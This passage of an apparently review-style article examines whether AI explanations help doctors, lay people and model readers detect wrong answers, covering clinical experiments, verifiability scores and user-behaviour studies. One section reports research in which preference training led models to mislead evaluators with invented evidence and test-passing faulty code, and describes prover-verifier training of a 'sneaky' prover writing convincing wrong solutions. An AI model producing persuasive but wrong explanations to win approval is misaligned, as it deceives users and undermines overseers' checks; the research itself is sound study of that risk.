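One group of radiologists worked without AI. The other three got advice from a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers prompted differently for each group. One group got a short answer with little or no reasoning, another got a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, and the third got a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

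| Advice | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation contained errors. The largest gain was 12.2 percentage points, which the abstract reports as 12.2%. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations did 7.2 points better than those with short answers (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points better than those with lists (p = 0.004). Neither short answers nor lists significantly improved performance over no AI.

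Length does not explain these results. The lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189, yet the lists were the least helpful kind of advice.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists decide when to trust the model. This is plausible in comparison with the lists, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis far more often when it was at the top of a list. But they followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with both step-by-step explanations and short answers, so the steps did not help them reject more errors than short answers did. The figure for step-by-step explanations comes from only four cases.

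The prompts also changed the diagnoses themselves. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass behind it and tumours in her liver and elsewhere. The step-by-step response gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma that had started in the eye, while the list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not mention melanoma. A radiologist who did better with the step-by-step response in this case may have done so simply because its answer was better.

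The step-by-step format had one more right answer in 20 than the short-answer format, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 percentage points by which it outperformed short answers. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the step-by-step format kept its advantage. However, that adjustment treats all wrong diagnoses alike, though some errors are easier to spot than others. In a separate analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94% with steps, 96% with lists and 90% with short answers, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

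Based on the percentages, only about eight cases met this condition, and radiologists without AI already got 78% of them right. As the researchers point out, the comparison could therefore have missed a real benefit. It also does not show how much of the gain came from the explanations and how much from the better diagnoses that came with them.

Another weakness of the lists may explain why radiologists followed them so readily. GPT-4's list for the eye patient gave arguments against the alternatives to its first choice, whereas the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested gave arguments against the system's own answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five also looks complete, so a doctor may stop considering diagnoses that are not on it.

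The step-by-step explanations may not have described how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses either. The explanation for the eye patient gives the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the findings that support it. Language models write text in order, so the reasons written after the diagnosis could not have led to it, and any help the explanation gave was as an argument for the diagnosis.

### Why the two experiments differ

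The results for doctors disagree less than they first appear to. Compared with a bare or short answer, written explanations changed primary care physicians' accuracy by −8.1 points (interval −20.7 to +4.4) and radiologists' accuracy by +7.2 points (interval +0.3 to +14.2). A benefit of between 1 and 4 points would fit both intervals. The difference between the two estimates is only just larger than chance would readily explain, even before accounting for GPT-4's extra right answers.

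Xu and colleagues fixed the diagnosis and varied the explanation, so they measured the effect of the explanation alone. Spitzer and colleagues compared whole responses, which matters more to a hospital choosing a prompt, but their method can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the diagnosis.

The AI's error rate explains little of the difference between the experiments. The AI was wrong in about 21% of the physicians' skin cases, close to its error rates in radiology of 20% for step-by-step explanations and 25% for short answers.

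The radiologists could probably check more of what they read, because each case description stated the main findings, such as the mass behind the eye and the tumours in the liver. A radiologist could confirm that a step matched the description and consider whether the findings fitted the diagnosis. The physicians and lay people had only a photograph, and whether a border is irregular is a matter of judgement.

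Radiologists followed 91% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step explanation was sound and 94% when it contained an error, so these results do not show that they checked each step. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis and ignored the faulty reasoning, or read the explanation too quickly to notice the error. Neither experiment recorded what doctors looked at, although researchers have used eye-tracking to do this with intensive-care doctors.

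### The role of expertise

Expertise could help because experts can spot a bad reason and, after rejecting a wrong answer, are more likely to know the right one. People in several earlier experiments lacked the second advantage. They learned to doubt the AI but did no better on their own.

The primary care physicians were not experts on these skin conditions, as their 11.5% accuracy shows. The best evidence on specialists in dermatology is a 2025 experiment in *Nature Communications*, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*. It found that dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave explanations than with one that did not. This modest benefit is consistent with the results of both 2026 experiments.

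To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. The share classed as deferential was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and lower by about the same amount among people who knew more about skin disease. This comparison is fairer than the one with lay people, but it uses the same measure, which counts ignorance as deference. In the preprint's figures, deference did not fall steadily with clinical experience, and people with more than 20 years' experience were not significantly less deferential than those with one to three. This does not match Columbia DBMI's article, which says that resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience.

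In the radiology experiment, step-by-step explanations also worked better than lists, both for general radiologists and for specialists working on cases in their own field. All the participants were trained to read scans, so the experiment can't show how people without that training would respond.

Users' expertise also affects how much they should defer to an AI. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports a French study in which an AI model classified skin lesions better than readers with less than three years' experience but worse than experts with more than ten. An explanation that only makes users more willing to agree with such a model could therefore help beginners and harm experts, although people usually fear the opposite.

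In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing levels of explanation for an AI's breast cancer recommendations. More explanation did not always improve the clinicians' trust or diagnoses.

### Differences between individual clinicians

Even people in the same profession can respond differently to the same kind of explanation. In 2025, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* described a study in which ten sonographers used ultrasound images of the baby's head to estimate how far pregnancies had progressed. The study had three stages, at least 24 hours apart. The sonographers saw only the images in the first stage, images with an AI's estimates in the second, and images with both estimates and explanations in the third. They also rated their confidence at each stage.

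The explanations made some sonographers more accurate and others less accurate. An average over all ten would hide this, and the averages in the two larger experiments would hide any such differences too. If an explanation raises accuracy by five points for half of the users and lowers it by five for the other half, the average effect is zero, but a hospital would still want to know which users it helps and which it harms.

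With only ten people, some of these differences may be due to chance. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice or growing familiarity with the AI could also have affected the results. The images lacked the measurements clinicians normally use to estimate the age of a pregnancy, which removed the most obvious way to check the AI.

### What vignettes leave out

All these experiments used vignettes, prepared cases that participants judge without treating a patient. Xu and colleagues' participants did not know the patient's age or medical history. In a clinic, a doctor who doubted the AI could ask how long a rash had been there, feel it, order a biopsy or see the patient again a week later.

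The lay people's task was also artificial. In real life, someone worried about a mole has to decide whether to see a doctor, and missing a melanoma is much worse than having a harmless mole checked. In the experiment, the AI's help raised average accuracy by making people 11 points better at recognising harmless moles, but they became no better at recognising melanomas.

Half of the photographs showed melanoma, which is far rarer among the moles that people worry about. Suppose the classifier is right about 83% of melanomas and 83% of harmless moles. Then 83% of its melanoma warnings in the experiment would be correct, but only about 5% would be correct if one in 100 photographs showed melanoma. GPT-4V could write the same explanation in both situations, but the explanation would justify far less confidence in the second.

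The choice of cases also made the physicians' AI look more accurate than it was. Its balanced accuracy was about 48% on the four main diseases in a broader set of test images, but Xu and colleagues selected cases so that it would be right about 79% of the time.

A vignette also gives doctors little chance to learn how reliable a system is. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows a team that developed an AI system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The clinicians who used it compared its output with their own judgement, using a graph of its predictions for successive five-second periods, and did not ask for detailed explanations. When the system put one infant's risk at 76%, the clinicians took this into account but concluded that the risk was low.

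The team took such comparisons as a sign that clinicians could trust this form of explanation. Repeating the comparisons over many patients could give clinicians a track record for the system, which 10 or 20 vignettes cannot. But agreement with a clinician's own judgement is good evidence of the system's accuracy only if that judgement is good. When the system and the clinician disagree, as they did about this infant, clinicians may have to wait until the child is older to find out which was right.

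## Tests of whether explanations make errors easier to find

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most have compared only a few kinds of explanation from one or two AI systems. Researchers can compare many more by having language models read the explanations instead, but the results matter only if the models respond roughly as people would. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models this way to measure *error verifiability*, its term for how well an explanation helps a reader tell whether an answer is right.

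### A score that blind agreement cannot raise

A reader first judges each answer without its explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, because the answer may be right or wrong and the reader may accept or reject it. A reader then judges the same answers with their explanations. The score is the share of these later judgements that are correct, averaged over the four groups:

$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, accepted}}+v_{\text{right, rejected}}+v_{\text{wrong, accepted}}+v_{\text{wrong, rejected}}\right)$$

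Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a reader who sees its explanations accepts every answer. The reader's judgements are 90% accurate, but the score is only 0.5:

| Answer | First judgement, without the explanation | Reader who then accepts everything | Reader who then ignores the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 0 | 0 |
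| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The score resembles the AUC for yes-or-no judgements, except that it gives equal weight to the answers the reader initially misjudged and those the reader initially got right.

A high score does not prove that the explanations helped. A reader who judged every answer from scratch and was correct 85% of the time in each group would score 0.85 even if the explanations were useless. The score is more informative when used to compare two explanations of the same answer.

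### How closely the models matched students

To check their model readers against people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 university students and chose 40 competition maths problems, ten from each group. Each student judged eight answers without explanations and eight others with them. Students could not use scratch paper and had at most four minutes per answer.

The students were correct 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements and could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. These students needed little help, since they had to pass a test of judging AI solutions to enter the study. The participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, by contrast, did little better than chance when they saw only the answer.

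Three small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged the same 40 answers. Their agreement with the students, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.07 when they judged bare answers immediately. It rose to 0.48 when they could reason first, and it was 0.50 when they saw the explanations and answered immediately. Zhu and colleagues used the last two settings in all their other tests.

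They describe the agreement as high, but readers who are usually correct will usually agree. With explanations, the students were 80.9% accurate and the models 84.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, and equally common on right and wrong answers, they would still agree on

$$0.809\times0.848+0.191\times0.152\approx 71.5\%$$

of the answers. Half the answers were right, so chance agreement is about 50%, and kappa would be (0.715 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.43. The same calculation for bare answers gives 0.47. The observed figures are only slightly higher, so they are weak evidence that the same explanations mislead models and people, which is what a stand-in for human readers most needs to get right.

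The check also covered only maths. On factual questions, a model reader may have been trained on facts that most people don't know, and a person may be swayed by a claim that the model correctly labels as false.

### Preference training and stronger models

Zhu and colleagues tracked two open-weight models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through training. Each began as a base model that only continued text. It was then trained on example answers, followed by *preference training*, which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of answer raters prefer.

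On grade-school maths, preference training raised Tulu's accuracy from 66% to 82% but lowered its verifiability from 0.854 to 0.823. Verifiability fell most for wrong answers that readers had at first accepted. Explanations led readers to reject 72% of these answers before preference training, but only 60% afterwards.

Across the two models and four sets of questions, verifiability was higher in the finished model than in the base model in all eight comparisons, and it rose slightly during preference training in six. These results are more favorable than the paper's conclusion that training leaves verifiability "flat or worse". However, in every comparison, readers accepted more right answers after preference training and rejected fewer wrong ones, averaged over the groups, as one would expect if the explanations had become more convincing whether or not the answers were right.

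The comparison between finished models looks worse for the stronger ones. These are the results for grade-school maths:

| Model | Accuracy | Verifiability | Wrong answers rejected (average of the two groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 0.760 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 0.804 | 68% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88% | 0.788 | 64% |
| Grok 4 | 93% | 0.627 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 0.569 | 17% |
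| Llama 4 Maverick | 97% | 0.640 | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 98% | 0.653 | 26% |

Readers accepted more than 88% of right answers from every model, so nearly all the difference came from wrong answers. The pattern was similar on most other questions, but on competition maths Llama 4 Maverick was 90% accurate and had the highest verifiability of all seven models.

A more accurate model's errors may be harder to find mainly because they occur on harder questions, rather than because its explanations are better written. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each set, and a model with 98% accuracy gets only about four of 200 wrong. Those four are probably hard questions, on which a small model acting as the reader would struggle whatever the explanation contained. A weaker model also makes mistakes on easy questions, where the reader can see the error without help. The study did not separate the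 quality of the explanations from the difficulty of the questions. Either way, users of a more accurate model encounter fewer errors but have more trouble finding them.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measured how often weaker models could finish a problem when given the first part of a larger model's reasoning trace. It used only questions that all the larger models had answered correctly. Across 12 models and about 84,000 traces, more accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, but the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next most accurate, ranked first. Helpful traces were also easier for weak models to check in maths and logic, but this pattern was less clear for questions that depended on facts.

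### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues next kept each answer fixed and rewrote its explanation. They tried three changes of style (numbered steps, more formal prose and simpler prose) and two methods that add information.

The first method, *reflect-and-rephrase*, needs several other solutions to the same problem but no answer key. A model compares them with the original, notes where they disagree, and rewrites the explanation to point out the doubtful steps. The second, *oracle-rephrase*, needs an outside fact-checker. A small model lists the claims in the explanation, a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 4.5) marks each as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and the small model adds visible notes to the doubtful claims.

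The table gives the range of changes in verifiability across explanations from Llama 3.1, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2:

| Rewriting | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | Academic subjects | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
| Comparison with other solutions | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
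| Outside fact-checking | not tested | not tested | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Comparing solutions helped with maths because a slip in one attempt often doesn't recur in the next. With Tulu's answers to grade-school problems, readers rejected 61% of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first, up from 42%. But a model may repeat a common misconception in every attempt, in which case the attempts agree and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. On questions involving such misconceptions, the method made readers 10 to 23 percentage points less likely to reject the wrong answers that had fooled them.

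Fact-checking worked on both kinds of factual question, but it requires a checker with more knowledge than the model that wrote the explanation. A user with access to such a checker might do better to ask it the question directly. On academic questions answered by Llama 3.1, readers who saw the notes still accepted about half of the wrong answers they had accepted at first. People might overlook such notes more often, since many accepted Theta's wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself.

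Hedging the explanations did not help much. The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the explanations for the least confident answers to sound unsure. If confidence had been a good guide to errors, this selective hedging should have worked better than hedging all the explanations or none. It usually did not, and the gains were mostly below 0.02. Steyvers and colleagues found a clear benefit from matching wording to confidence, but their models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

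Choosing among five attempts at an answer was no more reliable. On competition maths, picking the attempt that Llama 3.1 rated most likely to be true raised accuracy by 4 points but lowered verifiability by 0.05.

Presentation can affect how well people find errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 people to find errors in solutions to grade-school maths problems. The detection rate was 73.5% for people who read ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% for people who read the same reasoning in interactive layouts, which coloured the variables and mostly revealed one step at a time. People were also slightly faster with the interactive layouts. A model checking the solutions would not get this benefit, because it reads plain text and doesn't lose its place on a screen.

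Of the 500 solutions in the pool, 450 contained an error, so someone who suspected every solution would usually have been right, although participants also had to identify the faulty step. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is 90% accurate would also usually be right, for the opposite reason. Scoring people separately on correct and incorrect solutions, then averaging the two scores, would address both problems.

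### Training on human approval

Preference training could make wrong answers more convincing even if nobody intends it to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people usually rate a model's answers, a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss an error, they score the wrong answer as highly as a right one. Training can therefore raise a model's ratings either by making it right more often or by making its errors harder to notice.

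In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and generated arguments for its answers. With the story available to them, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, which ten students had ten minutes to test.

After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the share of a model's outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. On questions about stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. People also accepted 48% of incorrect programs, up from 30%. The trained model's answers contained more believable invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder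 to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

This result became a standard example of the danger, but the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the story questions and found that it never gave the reward model the story. It gave the model being trained only the story's opening, which lacked enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. That model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the main way for it to earn more reward was to argue better.

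When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher rewards no longer came with lower accuracy. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as rewards rose. The original result was therefore fragile in more than one way. They retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests on people. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

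In a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, some of the original researchers argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a hurried rater who can't check a long source. That is a fair description of some raters, but it means the experiment is evidence about training in which neither the model nor its judge can find out the truth. It provides little evidence about how much RLHF misleads people when the model and judge can find it out.

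Other evidence is consistent with the original paper. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers rated perfect to more than 80%, and increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Training for legibility

Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to please raters, but it can make the reasoning unreadable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model at OpenAI this way on grade-school maths. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

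Their remedy was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. In each round, the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover then trains in two roles. The helpful role rewards it for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role rewards it for wrong solutions that do. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles, so it learns to reject the kinds of wrong solutions that fooled the previous one. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every right solution from the helpful prover and no wrong solution from either role. In terms of the likelihood ratio, only right answers would then have convincing explanations.

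Over the rounds of training, people checked the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although the prover was trained to convince only a small model. This is better evidence for using models as stand-ins for human readers than the kappa of 0.5, because explanations changed to suit a model also became easier for people to check. People also got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers think may be flawed. If that finding holds, the method also produces a model skilled at writing subtle errors. Training failed when the verifier was far too small or as large as the prover.

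A solution can be legible without describing how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues make this distinction explicitly, and their method trains models to write explanations that better support their answers, not better accounts of how they reached them.

Training a model to be legible also reduces its accuracy, a loss known as the *legibility tax*. The legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answers. On grade-school maths, the pair was 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a version of the older method. The older method may have scored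 lower partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. The rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily.

Another approach trains a model's reasoning with several other models as listeners. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports an average legibility score of 94.1 for this method, while training only for correctness lowered the score by 2.1 points from its starting value. The legibility judge was again a language model, GPT-OSS 20B.

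## Observation of how people read and question explanations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers showed people an explanation and required them to judge the answer. Ordinary users can ignore the explanation, never open it, or check the answer elsewhere. In a few studies, researchers have observed what people do when they aren't asked to judge each answer.

### Where intensive-care doctors looked

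Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital simulation suite. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician examined a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, then told a nurse, played by a researcher, how much fluid to give over the next hour and what dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed a fictitious AI's recommended doses, and the physician could change the prescription. Four of the AI's recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

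Each recommendation appeared on screen with four explanations. The first described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The second gave the predicted effect of changing the dose on the patient's short-term risk of death. The third listed the five pieces of patient data that most affected the recommendation, and the fourth showed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI in training.

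The physicians' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times (fixations) when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, which was not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. That may be too strong, because 94 and 75 appear to be averages for each explanation. If so, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%. The researchers acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a difference of this size.

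A more serious limitation is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Their likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and a physician could not have worked out which kind of advice she had received by studying them harder, unless she noticed that they did not fit the dose. The physicians resisted the unsafe doses of the blood-pressure drug, ending up 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from them, compared with 0.04 for the safe doses. They probably recognised the extreme doses from their own training. The study can't show whether they would have looked longer at an explanation that contained a clue.

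Afterwards, the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 overall, but gave the past cases only 1.4. Yet they looked at the past cases the most relative to the space they took up, about 6.1 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 3.3 times for the list of patient data. The ratings did not correlate with how often physicians looked at any of the four explanations. One reason may be that the past cases contained more text and so took longer to read. A long gaze can also reflect interest or confusion.

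### Questions that users ask in conversation

The physicians knew that researchers were watching them. Records of real conversations avoid that problem, though they capture only what users type.

In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations that people had with its chatbot Claude during one week in January, each with several exchanges. Another Claude model recorded whether each conversation showed each of 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal clearly or checking a fact.

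In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations but questioned the results less:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
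| Built on or refined earlier exchanges | +9.7 |
| Asked Claude to explain its rationale | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

The last three differences are small, but the sample is large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. They also run against another pattern in the data. Users refined Claude's work more when there was an artifact, and conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. That alone should have led to slightly more questioning in conversations with artifacts.

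Anthropic offers three possible explanations. Users may think finished-looking work doesn't need questioning, in which case a polished artifact would affect them somewhat as a fluent explanation does. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less in the layout of an app than in a legal analysis. Finally, users may check artifacts where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code, testing the app or showing the draft to a colleague.

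The third possibility matters most for explanations. Someone who runs a program and sees it crash learns more than they would from Claude's account of its rationale. If users are testing outputs this way, it makes sense for them to ask fewer questions, because they have a better test. This possibility is less convincing for documents, which can't be run. The published figures combine documents with code and tools, so they can't be used to separate the two cases.

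The figures are also only correlations, as Anthropic says. Nobody randomly assigned users to receive either an artifact or the same content as ordinary chat. The 5.6-fold difference has a similar weakness, because users have more chances to question the reasoning in a longer conversation.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied individual replies rather than whole conversations. They took 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from two public collections and used a language model to classify the messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 28.7% of these cases, the user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user continued without visibly challenging it.

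Users question chatbots fairly often, at least in conversations they choose to publish or donate. But the count leaves out reactions to the last answer in every conversation, because no message follows it. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether a user left convinced or left to look the answer up.

The answers gave users little to inspect. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The saved records may have lost some links. An appeal to unnamed research resembles the empty explanations in the diet app because it looks like support but gives users nothing to check.

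Some of the records also include the model's reasoning trace. In conversations that began as a search for information, users who got an answer with a trace were more likely to dispute the answer than to ask for support for it. Perhaps they found something in the trace to object to. But people may ask different questions of models that produce traces, and the records don't show whether anyone read the trace.

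### Reactions that users keep to themselves

A user who doesn't question an answer may still doubt it. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to record their thoughts while using a chatbot for two tasks they chose, such as planning a trip. Participants noted why they sent messages and how they reacted to the replies. The chatbot could not see these notes. The study collected 10,174 thoughts from 2,155 conversations with 20 models.

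A language model sorted the reactions into five types:

| Reaction to the chatbot's reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Affirmation | 72.2% |
| Content not relevant enough | 11.9% |
| Dislike of the presentation | 6.4% |
| Wrong scope | 6.1% |
| Partial satisfaction | 3.4% |

None of these types covers doubt about whether the reply was true. People mostly seem to have judged whether a reply was useful. The lack of a category for doubt is weak evidence that they rarely questioned a reply's accuracy, since a remark such as "that doesn't sound right" would have had to go under another heading. Many of the tasks also concerned travel, food and everyday life, where a good reply is often a matter of taste.

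The notes are more informative about what conversation logs miss. Jin and colleagues found about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in people's thoughts but only 450 in their messages from the same conversations. People usually continued with the task whatever their reaction. If doubts about accuracy go unspoken as often as other complaints, counts like those of Anthropic and of Biswas and Lin could miss more than half of them.

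Affirmation rose from 67% of reactions early in a conversation to 79% later. The replies may have improved as the chatbot received more information about what people wanted, but people who disliked the early replies may also have given up sooner. The researchers point out that writing down reactions may have made participants think harder than usual. People can also report only the thoughts they are aware of.

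### How often people open sources and reasoning

No public log or survey appears to show how often chatbot users open the reasoning a model displays, or how much of it they read. Chatbot companies could measure this, but they don't seem to have published the figures.

The closest substitute for data on how often users open explanations is data on how often they open sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of Google users. When Google showed an AI-written overview above its search results, users clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. Skipping the sources isn't always a mistake, since some searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, may need no checking.

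Rates of checking references were higher in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, but still below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate. Better placement of sources may not be enough to make people check them more. *Seeing to Think* (2026) compared four ways of displaying sources, and with all four, people opened the full text less than once per round of the task.

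Low uptake can do more than dilute a benefit. Suppose an explanation makes people who open it 30 percentage points more likely to catch a wrong answer, but reassures the others, who become 5 points less likely to catch it. If a share *u* of users open it, the average change is

$$30u-5(1-u)$$

At *u* = 12%, this is −0.8 points, so an explanation that helps everyone who reads it still leaves users slightly worse off on average. It helps on average only if more than one in seven users open it. This calculation assumes the reassurance occurs, which won't always be true. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who didn't click the links did no worse than people who had no links.

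Specialists may behave differently. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released logs of 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions from two research assistants run by the Allen Institute for AI. Users could click a citation to see the passage that supported a claim, and they engaged more with this evidence as they gained experience with the tools. However, researchers need sources for their own papers, so clicking a citation does not necessarily mean that they doubted the answer.

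Small studies suggest why people might leave visible reasoning unread. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people described reasoning traces as too long, repetitive and hard to follow when the model corrected itself. Some read the initial plan, some looked for key assumptions, and others watched for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several preferred to check the answer in a browser or against what they already knew. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), people could edit a model's reasoning as it worked but seldom did. One participant had always wanted such a tool, while others saw no need to look at the steps.

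### Making reasoning and evidence easier to inspect

A better layout might help if length and disorder discourage readers. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces into interactive diagrams. A second model divided each trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the solution, and summarised each phase. Readers could click a summary to see the original text. Eighteen people each reviewed three traces, one as plain text and one in each of two diagram styles.

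People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the diagrams (a median score of 1.5 out of 2) than with plain text (a median of 1). They also found the work easier, and 17 of the 18 preferred a diagram. One participant said they missed things in the plain-text trace because they gave up reading it. But people judged the model's answers no more accurately with the diagrams. They were correct in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, 17 with one diagram and 16 with the other, and their confidence was about the same with all three formats.

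Much of this is because the problems were easy. One was to work out how many clips a girl sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which most people can do without reading a trace. Zhou and colleagues, who used solutions that mostly contained errors, did find that interactive layouts helped people catch them. Felder and colleagues also do not claim that the traces accurately describe what the model did, so a better summary of a trace doesn't necessarily show a better understanding of the model.

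In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that makes evidence easier to inspect. It splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers, and uses red cards to show relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA did two tasks, one with this tool and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source passages. In each task, they had to improve a 300-word AI draft about papers on Mars missions and could question a chatbot about the papers.

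The team measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{\text{words added, deleted or replaced}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The calculation ignores common words such as "the".

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
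| Confidence in their own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

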